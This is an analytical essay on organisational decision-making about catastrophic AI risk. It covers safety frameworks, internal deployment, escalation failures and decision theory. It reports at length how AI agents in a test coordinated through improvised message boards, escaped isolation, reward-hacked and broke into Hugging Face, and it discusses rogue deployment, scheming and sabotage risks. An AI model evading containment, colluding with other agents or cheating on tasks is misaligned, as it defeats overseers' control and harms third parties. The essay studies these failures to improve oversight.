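# Building organisations able to make sound decisions about catastrophic AI risk

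## The problem and the people who decide

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a few exist, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their staff decide when to train a more capable model, what it may do during tests, who may use it and whether to release it. Some of these decisions affect catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction.

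Can an AI company still make bad decisions about catastrophic risks if most of its people are capable and well-meaning, and if so, can that be changed? Suppose a researcher notices something odd in a test and assumes the safety team knows. The safety team does know, but lists it as one of thirty items in a summary that an executive reads the night before a launch. Nobody has been foolish or careless, but the company goes ahead without anyone having weighed the danger.

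How much a company's judgement matters depends on how much of the risk it controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk that much, but grants that developers can make it much worse by blundering. Sound judgement is worth having on either view, and if Mowshowitz is right, it has to include the ability to conclude that a model should not exist yet.

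### Safety frameworks and thresholds

Most of these decisions now fall under a safety framework, a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. METR, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published such a framework by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

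A framework works through thresholds, which are results fixed in advance that require a stated action once reached. OpenAI has two, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with "High" capability must have adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that does AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by machines has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

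Frameworks that set risk thresholds for AI models narrow the room for judgement, but a good deal remains, because a group of people still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff combine test scores with other evidence into an overall judgement, and they have sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because they could not rule it out. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which tests will settle the matter. The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. OpenAI's legal definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while Anthropic has in mind threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems.

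### The stages of a model's life

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei describes runs that last months and occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Researchers choose the data and the methods, but executives usually decide whether and when to begin because so much money is at stake. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved its next pretraining run from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company wanted the extra six weeks for staffing and technical changes, and that Amodei attributed the delay to caution rather than to a particular safety problem.

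The next stage is further training by reward, which engineers call reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring process grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Researchers design the tasks and the scoring, and they run the work day to day. A model at this stage may already be running code and using tools with internet access, so a mistake can reach the outside world long before release. A researcher can halt one run, but only executives can order a halt across the company. OpenAI made such a halt in the summer of 2026, stopping reward training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned run when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) in August.

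The reason was an accident in the next stage, testing. Here staff measure what the model can do and how it behaves, often with outside assessors. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher. Some weeks earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

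A decision of this kind depends on escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it. In June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed the default, so staff who are unsure are now expected to stop. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

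Internal use is a company's own use of a model, before or without releasing it to the public. Staff may use the model to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. The rules for internal use are looser than those for release. OpenAI applies the procedures in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has released, but to internal models only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around its overseers. Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, so it may already be using the model when the analysis appears. Scripps News reports that in November 2026 Anthropic added a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help with research on future ones.

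Decisions about release follow the most formal procedure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a committee of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a periodic Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, ordinarily learn of the decision afterwards. Governments have also begun to intervene in releases. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners in mid-2026 at the US government's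 request, and the Trump administration later cleared a broad launch.

These are mostly the companies' own accounts of their procedures, and influence may work differently in practice. In these accounts, the most senior people make the slow, visible decisions about whether to start a large training run and whether to release the resulting model. In between, engineers and researchers make many quick decisions, sometimes in half an hour, and produce the evidence that the senior people later rely on. A chief executive who signs a Risk Report without looking for information elsewhere must therefore rely on what its drafters and critics put into it.

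### Judging a decision apart from its result

The standard for judging whether a company decides well is decision quality, which means how good a choice was given what could be known when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Chance can lead a good decision to a bad outcome, or the reverse.

In a hypothetical case, staff see an alert during a test, and their evidence supports a one-in-twenty chance that carrying on will cause $100 million of damage. Stopping would cost $1 million in lost time. Carrying on has an expected cost of 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million, so stopping is the better choice. If the staff carry on anyway, then nineteen times in twenty there will be no damage, the company will save $1 million, and everyone involved will wrongly conclude that they can ignore such alerts.

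The lesson is wrong, and repetition makes it more persuasive. If the same team makes the same bad choice on ten alerts, each with an independent 5% risk, the chance that all ten end quietly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That spotless record is some evidence of safety, but far less than most people would feel they had. An observer who starts out thinking it equally likely that such alerts carry a 5% risk or a 0.1% risk should lower their confidence in the 5% figure from 50% to about 49% after one quiet outcome, and to about 38% after ten.

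Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and monetary gambles to undergraduates and told them how each had turned out. The students rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. The first of the paper's five studies had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people recruited online and found the bias again. Ratings by students and online volunteers cannot show how large the effect is among engineers who know their own systems, but the bias does not depend on ignorance of the subject.

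Anyone who reads about OpenAI's on-call staff today knows that a breach followed, and will be inclined to judge them more harshly because of it. A fair judgement depends on what a careful person would have concluded on 27 June. Their choice still looks poor by that standard, because agents were moving through the company's network by a route they had improvised, and stopping one test would have lost little. The choice would have been just as poor without the breach in July, though probably nobody outside the company would have heard of it.

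### Arnold's argument

In March 2023, half a year before the first safety framework, Raymond Arnold described the organisational problem in terms that still apply. Arnold had spent a decade trying to change group cultures, and had been talking to researchers and middle managers at AI companies. In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, Arnold (2023) criticised a family of plans for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended.

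The plans are roughly for a company to build a weak AI and use it to find ways of aligning stronger ones. The company then gradually makes its systems more powerful, using a collection of techniques to keep them in check. Some AIs help with research, others watch for signs of deception or long-term scheming, and staff test all of them with simulated chances to escape. The plans end with the company having a powerful AI that it can trust and doing something useful with it.

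People argued a lot about whether the techniques would work. Arnold pointed out that the plans also assumed, usually without saying so, that the organisation would apply its techniques every time and would put the project on hold if the next system looked too dangerous. At each increase in power, somebody has to ask whether the next model is safe to run, and an indefinite pause must be a possible answer. Arnold thought that everyone with real influence, including engineers, must treat being ready to stop as one of their main duties. Without that, the plan amounts to building the dangerous system and hoping nothing goes wrong.

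The premise matters more now because companies have moved towards these plans. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Anthropic intends to log all critical activity in its AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

Arnold and the company staff disagreed on three points. The first was whether a company can hire large numbers of people without becoming bloated and hard to steer. Arnold advised founders to stay small until the culture is sound. The second was whether a company can speed up for now and pause later if it has no explicit plan for stopping that its employees understand and support. The third was whether employees will follow the safety process at all, since they can say they support it without following it, work around it, or leave for a company with fewer restrictions.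 The staff agreed that these problems were hard but felt much less urgency about them than Arnold did.

This is one person's report of private conversations. Arnold doesn't say how many people held each view, and admits to some confusion about exactly where they disagreed. Later events partly resolve the second point. OpenAI stopped much of its training in 2026 and Anthropic delayed a training run, so frontier companies can pause. But OpenAI did so after a breach, Anthropic set a date for resuming, and neither pause was the open-ended halt that the plans may one day require.

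The third point is about safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine how people treat danger when no rule applies and no manager is watching. Arnold thought culture mattered more than process, because people who accept only the letter of a rule will find the easiest way to satisfy it. A former worker in a biological laboratory had told Arnold that staff there put in the least safety effort they could get away with, and that the heads of laboratories argued for the lowest safety category they could plausibly claim. One recollection is thin evidence about an industry, but it shows how a place can have strict rules and people who know the danger, and still drift towards doing the minimum.

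### Why ordinary management is a poor guide

All companies struggle with growth, half-followed procedures and plans that nobody wants to abandon. Many do well anyway, largely because they find out when they are wrong. A shop that sets its prices badly sees its revenue fall within weeks. A frontier AI company may make dozens of decisions about catastrophic risk without ever learning whether it was close to disaster, and as the arithmetic above shows, a run of decisions without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. Arnold drew the same contrast with hospitals, where mistakes are visible and everyone wants to avoid them.

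Ordinary companies can also learn from failure. They launch a product, see what breaks and fix it. This works for most faults in an AI model, so people come to rely on it, but it doesn't work in the worst cases. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems capable of sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. That damage could not be repaired, and perhaps nobody would notice it at the time.

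Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which all the companies might be better off if they all slowed down, but any company that slows down alone loses ground. Anthropic rewrote its policy around this problem. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. The current version separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. Anthropic's reasoning is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace.

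That may well be true, but every company can make the same argument at the same time, each correctly describing the others, and it always favours going ahead. Anthropic has made some allowance for this. When a decision to proceed rests largely on the claim that its models add little to the danger already posed by everyone else's, the board and the trust must explicitly agree before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the Risk Report.

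## Which decisions carry most of the risk

A frontier AI company makes thousands of choices a year and can examine only a few closely, so anyone who wants to improve its judgement has to choose where to start. Eight decisions are the obvious places. The ratings below are rough judgements because no measurements exist. "Weights" are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

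| Decision | Stakes | Reversibility | Who decides | Time to deliberate | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | High | Low: the finished model remains a target for thieves | A few executives | Months | Slow and partial |
| Resuming after an incident | High if nobody understands the cause | Fair, if staff notice new trouble quickly | Incident responders, sometimes executives | Hours to weeks | Good only if the same fault returns |
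| Using a new model for the company's own research | High and rising | Fair for access, poor for work already done | Research leaders and executives | Often very little | Poor: outsiders see almost nothing |
| Releasing the model | High | Fair on the company's own servers, none for published weights | Executives, with advisers | Weeks | The best of the eight |
| Protecting the weights | High | None after a theft | Security staff, within a budget that executives set | Years to prepare, minutes in an attack | Poor: a theft may go unnoticed |
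| Dividing staff and computing power between capability and safety | Indirect but wide | Fair, though lost time stays lost | A few executives | Months | Very poor |
| Telling outsiders about a danger | High if they can act on it | None once told | Executives and lawyers | Hours to weeks | Mixed |
| Joining common limits | Very high if rivals join too | Fair | Chief executives, boards and governments | Months to years | Slow |

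METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that training a model is much less reversible than using it internally or releasing it, even though staff can stop a training run at any time. A company can end the risks of using a model by withdrawing it from staff or customers, but once the model exists, someone can steal it, even if training never resumes. This comparison slightly overstates how reversible internal use and release are, because withdrawing a model does not undo anything it has already done.

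The risk in how a company divides its staff and computing power is easy to overlook because no single day's choice looks dangerous. But a company that gives its safety team too few people and too little computing power in spring will lack the evidence it needs to decide on a release in autumn. Anthropic admits that safety work is hard to staff and fund because it can run against immediate commercial priorities. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, partly to force itself to do the work.

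The law settles part of what to tell outsiders. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines such incidents narrowly, so theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. Companies therefore remain free to keep quiet about many near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

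Common limits could matter more than anything else in the table because they would change what every company does. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic also wants AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors. A chief executive can offer to join such limits but cannot bring them about alone.

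### What an improvement is worth

A simple formula gives a first idea of where effort should go:

value of improvement = rise in the chance of choosing rightly × difference in outcome between the choices

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company is deciding whether to start a training run, and the wrong choice would add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If better advice raises the company's chance of choosing correctly from 70% to 80%, it lowers the risk by 0.10 × 2, or 0.2 percentage points.

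Suppose the company instead raises its chance of getting each of fifty small decisions right from 90% to 95%, and a mistake in any of them adds 0.01 points to the risk. This lowers the expected risk by 50 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.025 points. Improving the one large decision lowers it by eight times as much.

When a company ranks its decisions by risk, it has to count only the difference its own choice makes after everyone else has responded. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, holding back a release changes less than it appears to. But an accident with the company's own unreleased model can happen only if the company runs that model, so decisions about internal use should rank higher than the little attention they get suggests.

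Decisions also vary a lot in how much more deliberation could improve them. Executives may already spend weeks on a release decision, so another week might barely raise the chance of choosing correctly. An afternoon of discussion might greatly improve a decision that nobody has discussed before.

### When disasters grow from routine choices

The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit this arithmetic well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several decisions behind it that few people would have considered momentous. The company tested its models on isolated computers but let those computers reach an internal service for installing software, which the agents used as a message board and a route to the internet. It used weaker safeguards in the tests than it uses for released models, to see what the models could do. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898,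 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach.

Each of these choices had an ordinary reason. Together with the on-call decision of 27 June to let a test continue, they allowed the agents to break into another company.

The sum above is misleading here because it assigns every small mistake a fixed amount of harm, whereas real precautions back each other up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster requires three precautions to fail at once, and that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Halving all three failure rates reduces it to 1 in 8,000. But if two of the precautions have already failed unnoticed, only the third can prevent the disaster, and the person responsible for it sees only a routine alert. If one overstretched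 team looks after all three, the precautions will also tend to fail together, and the chance of disaster could approach 1 in 10.

The ranking is sensitive to the estimates even without such chains. If a small mistake adds 0.08 points of risk instead of 0.01, the fifty small decisions together account for as much risk as the large one, and nobody knows these quantities to within a factor of eight.

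So the objection does rule out ranking decisions by how senior the decision-makers are or how solemnly they decide. But a company can't deliberate over every routine choice. Many routine choices repeat a policy that somebody set once, such as what an isolated test computer can reach or which safeguards a test must have. Such a policy governs thousands of runs, so it belongs among the large decisions even if an engineer settled it in ten minutes.

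The decision to resume work after an incident is also among those that carry the most risk. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had taken down the software service, OpenAI's security team opened an incident. Staff blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. The leaders handling the incident did not know that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. By 8 July the agents had built another board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. A restart feels like a return to normal, so people give it little thought. Yet the company has just received evidence of danger, and waiting longer is less disruptive than at most other times because the work has already stopped.

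### Internal use as a separate decision

OpenAI had never meant to release the model behind most of the breach, so a safety procedure that began at release would not have examined it.

METR describes three ways a model can cause serious harm before release: someone can steal it, employees can misuse it in secret, or the model can pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research, copying its own weights to outside computers or persuading people to help it. Testing just before release cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

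Internal use is especially sensitive because of the kind of work involved. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. A model with hidden faults or hostile aims could use such access to distort safety research or corrupt the data that trains its successor. Anthropic's policy likewise states that in the near term the danger of sabotage will probably be greatest from AI systems widely used inside AI companies, because they could manipulate both the training of later systems and the evidence about whether those systems are safe. A mistake about internal use can therefore undermine later decisions about training and release.

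AI companies already rely heavily on AI systems to help develop new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes delegating a growing share of this work to them. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and WPXI reports that its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Companies can therefore see their progress slow with each week they delay using a new model for research, while the danger of using it is mostly hidden from them.

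The size of the danger is uncertain. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it highly resistant to countermeasures, and it expected that resistance to grow substantially within months. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, so METR does not seem to have overstated agents' ability to start a rogue deployment.

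Outside pressure is weakest on companies' internal use of their models, where it would be most useful. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a released model misbehaves, users complain and the company often fixes the problem, but internal use produces no such signals. The law has started to cover the decision to use a model internally. The California act requires large developers to explain how they review risks before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, whereas releasing a model requires a public report. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use at all.

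*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies test a model for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its makers did not intend, before using it internally. It also proposes one body to oversee decisions about internal use and another to supervise that use day to day. Nobody has shown that such bodies would make better decisions than the people who decide now, but they would at least require someone to make a decision. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosures that could also serve as the agenda for making it, including how long the model works without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

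If a company doesn't decide on internal use separately from public release, it can mistake keeping a model secret for being cautious. Daily Sabah reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and quotes Anthropic's reply that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Saunders's principles

William Saunders worked for three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for AI that can do most of what humans can. After resigning, Saunders published eight principles for high-risk decisions, meaning those where there are reasonable arguments that one option carries some risk of disaster or worse. The principles guard against making such decisions badly and against racing to build a dangerous technology without needing to. Saunders prefers rules to case-by-case calculation because whoever does the calculating may be biased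 or misled without knowing it.

The first principle is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow, so that people with a fortune or years of work at stake don't judge the risk alone. At a minimum, someone without a conflict of interest must help judge it.

The second is to impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. This guards against taking risks on the basis of a thin or one-sided case. Saunders suggests that the benefits might have to be about ten times the harms, to allow for errors in the estimate. A margin that large could rule out most work on dangerous models. Ruling it out may be right, but the margin would also tempt a company to inflate its estimate of the benefits.

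Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence a company might offer for a model's safety, from a feeling after limited use that the model is probably fine, at the bottom, to an argument that the scientific community broadly accepts and tests support, near the top. If a model has behaved dangerously and staff have blocked that behaviour without understanding it, Saunders considers the evidence unacceptable where catastrophe is possible, because nobody knows how many similar faults remain. OpenAI's restart in July came close to this situation.

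Saunders's example of acceptable evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Before the first test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Saunders could accept the test because the evidence that it would not seemed overwhelming, but thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. A reader objected that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the calculations until the day of the test. If so, the Manhattan Project may not have met Saunders's standard.

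Four principles concern races, in which people justify a harmful act by saying that it would be worse if someone else won:

- Write down in advance what would end the race, so that it does not outlive its reason.
- Keep checking how close the rival really is, to avoid racing against an imaginary one.
- Weigh the harm of the rival's victory against the harm of racing, so that winning does not come to seem worth any price.
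- Seriously try alternatives such as negotiation, because people who assume that talks will fail never hold them.

The seventh principle is to withhold power from people and structures that nobody can hold to account. People who start a project can easily lose control of what others do with it. Leo Szilárd, for example, helped persuade the American government to take up the atomic bomb, but his later petition about its use never reached President Truman. The last principle is to notice when one can no longer follow the other principles, perhaps because colleagues are withholding important information, rather than carrying on until it is too late to object. Saunders thinks the safest default for someone in that position is to leave.

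Saunders began developing these ideas when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework. The first draft did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the Critical level. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release High or Critical models unless it could reduce the risk. This is a small example, told by a participant, of a few employees improving a decision that would govern many later ones. The chief executive remained the main decision maker, which was one reason Saunders was uncomfortable.

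Arnold liked the principles but doubted the first one. A broad public is often confused, and an organisation that answers to everybody may end up acting on the lowest common denominator of their values. People misunderstand its statements, so it says less, until only its publicity department speaks. Arnold leaned towards a small group that examines the organisation closely and whose work a wider audience can follow, as with auditors and some boards. But a group that is too small or like-minded may miss what the organisation is getting wrong.

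A company could resolve much of this disagreement by requiring the consent of a few independent people for a training run and telling a much larger number what those few decided and why. That would still fall short of Saunders's ideal, in which people who bear the risk have some say in it.

### Changing decisions or changing outlook

Anyone trying to influence a company could use a ranking of decisions to pick one, find the few people who will make it, and explain to them why they should choose differently. Those people are not always at the top of the company, and they won't know what to do if they only vaguely agree that AI is dangerous.

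The rival view is that changing how key people see the problem matters more than winning particular decisions. An executive who is talked into delaying one release may revert to habit at the next, but one who understands why alignment is hard will apply that understanding to choices nobody has foreseen, even when no adviser is present. This is a serious advantage because many of the most important decisions about AI are still unknown.

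The same formula applies to the rival view. Suppose a change of outlook makes an executive 2 percentage points more likely to choose correctly on each of ten large decisions, where an error adds 2 points of risk. This reduces expected risk by 10 × 0.02 × 2, or 0.4 points, twice the value of the single improved decision in the earlier example. But outlooks are hard to change. If the attempt has a 30% chance of working, its expected value falls to 0.12 points, and it would need a 50% chance to match the single decision. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that outlook matters most for people who will make many large decisions, and that a single decision is the better target when it is close and we know who will make it.

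A change of outlook can also have unwelcome results. Elon Musk became alarmed about AI early and helped to found OpenAI, which is now one of the companies in the AI race. Asking executives about particular decisions is a way to check whether they have changed their minds about the danger. If they have, they should be able to name a test result that would make them call off a training run.

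## How warning signs reach the people who decide, or fail to

An executive may be able to name a test result that would make them call off a training run, but they still have to hear about that result. Usually someone much more junior sees it first. That person has to notice that something is wrong, judge it worth reporting and find somebody to report it to. The recipient then has to understand the report and act on it.

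### The arithmetic of handovers

After someone notices a danger, they have to report it, the report has to reach the right person, and that person has to understand it and then act on it. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the company acts on only 41% of the dangers its staff notice (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

A second channel, such as a safety team that any employee can contact without going through a manager, helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If each channel fails 59% of the time, both fail 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59), so the company now acts 65% of the time. Raising the success rate of every handover from 80% to 90% would have about the same effect, but everyone who handles a warning would have to change their habits.

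Real channels are less independent than this, because most of them end with the same few executives. If two channels share only the last handover, the figure drops only slightly, from 65% to 61%. But suppose the executive at the end is under pressure to ship a product and acts on only 20% of the warnings they understand. One channel then works 10% of the time and two work 15% of the time, and adding more channels could never raise the figure above 20%.

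Improving one handover can also weaken another. If a company makes reporting so easy that its responders receive a hundred alerts a week, nearly all of them false, they will give each one less thought.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

The warnings before the Hugging Face breach failed at several of these points. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
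|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The work continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | An internal software service failed, and responders found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
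| 7 July | No new warning | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Nothing | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

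Somebody at OpenAI had known about the message board since late May, and the 27 June responders also knew about it, but the information never reached the leaders handling the July incident. They saw only a compromised piece of software and responded sensibly, even telling its maker about the flaw. They might have thought harder about restarting if they had known that agents had been cooperating through that software for weeks.

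OpenAI doesn't explain whom the May team told, if anyone, or why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. 27 June was a Saturday and the July failure began on a national holiday, but it's unclear whether the timing mattered. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research can't settle these questions, because OpenAI asked for it to cover only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

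Other warnings did reach executives. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told executives, months before the breach, that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new precautions followed. Their account is anonymous, but the newspaper saw messages, and OpenAI's spokesperson answered in general terms that the company takes such concerns seriously. If the account is right, three of the four handovers worked and the last one failed, so better reporting channels would not have helped.

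OpenAI also missed some warning signs altogether. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher in Germany found that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts in May and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to find a way in. Two people familiar with a separate case, involving the software repository RubyGems, said OpenAI's staff learned that its agents were responsible only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, had found the activity.

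Warnings sometimes worked at OpenAI during the same months. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which the company gave to a limited number of its own staff. They saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and monitoring. This warning may have worked better because staff saw the failures during their own work, so it passed through fewer people before reaching those who could fix the problem.

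### OpenAI's account of causes and remedies

In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter account published the same day, it admits fault by writing "should" instead of "could", and adds that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

It also names other causes. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run them on these tests.

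Its remedies for escalation match the four handovers fairly closely. A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, leaves less to the judgement of whoever notices them. Naming in advance which teams must join a response means people don't have to guess whom to tell. Having security and alignment specialists respond together should help them understand what has happened. OpenAI is also writing down who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it, and is working on systems that would end a test automatically if the people paged don't answer.

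OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company tuned them for this kind of behaviour after learning what to look for. An alert had reached responders on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue. More monitoring would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

The new 30-minute rule, which makes pausing the default, probably matters more. The June responders could not have called their alert false, because they had traced it to something real. They would have had to pause if the company had classed the alert as severe enough for the rule to apply.

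By late September OpenAI was acting on some warnings. DT Next reports that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that the company paused training of its most advanced models and then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised. OpenAI made these decisions under intense public scrutiny, so they are weak evidence of what it will do once the attention fades.

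### "Rogue" agents and human choices

Much of the public discussion has called the agents "rogue". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object that the word hides decisions by management. People at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, loosened the rules for some work and restarted the tests. Nguyen and colleagues describe 64 days of operational failures, and argue that investigators who start by asking why a model misbehaved will help the company present the incident as unforeseeable. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, similarly calls the story of machines gone rogue a distraction from the real problem.

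The timeline supports much of this, since people knew about the message board and chose to continue. But the models' behaviour matters too. If a company fixed its escalation procedures but kept training models to cheat, it would soon face a worse emergency. "Management" is also too broad a term, because it covers both an executive who rejects a written warning and an on-call engineer who misjudges a weekend alert. These failures need different remedies.

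Investigators therefore need a method that covers both the models and the people. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the "human factors" methods used to investigate accidents in aviation and other dangerous industries. These methods treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes that runs from organisational practices down to one person's error. One widely used scheme has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions in which people were working, and the unsafe act.

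Ezell and colleagues build a similar chain for AI agents. Cognitive errors, in which the agent misunderstands something or decides badly, are closest to the harm. Contextual factors lie behind these errors and include the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. System factors are choices about design and development, including the training data, the learning method and the standing instructions.

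The Hugging Face breach had cognitive, contextual and system causes. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then made the cognitive error of reading another agent's "GO" as permission. Tasks that no model had ever solved were a contextual factor, and training that rewarded cheating was a system factor.

Somebody at the company chose the tasks and the training, so an investigator can also ask who decided, what they knew and what pressure they were under. The upper levels of the aviation scheme cover these questions, which the three categories of Ezell and colleagues don't. The pressure to finish tests on time and the unclear rules about who should stop a test would belong in those levels. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep activity logs and documentation of their systems and tools, which would help to explain what the agents did. To explain the decision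 of 27 June, an investigator would also need the on-call staff's notes and messages.

### Getting used to danger

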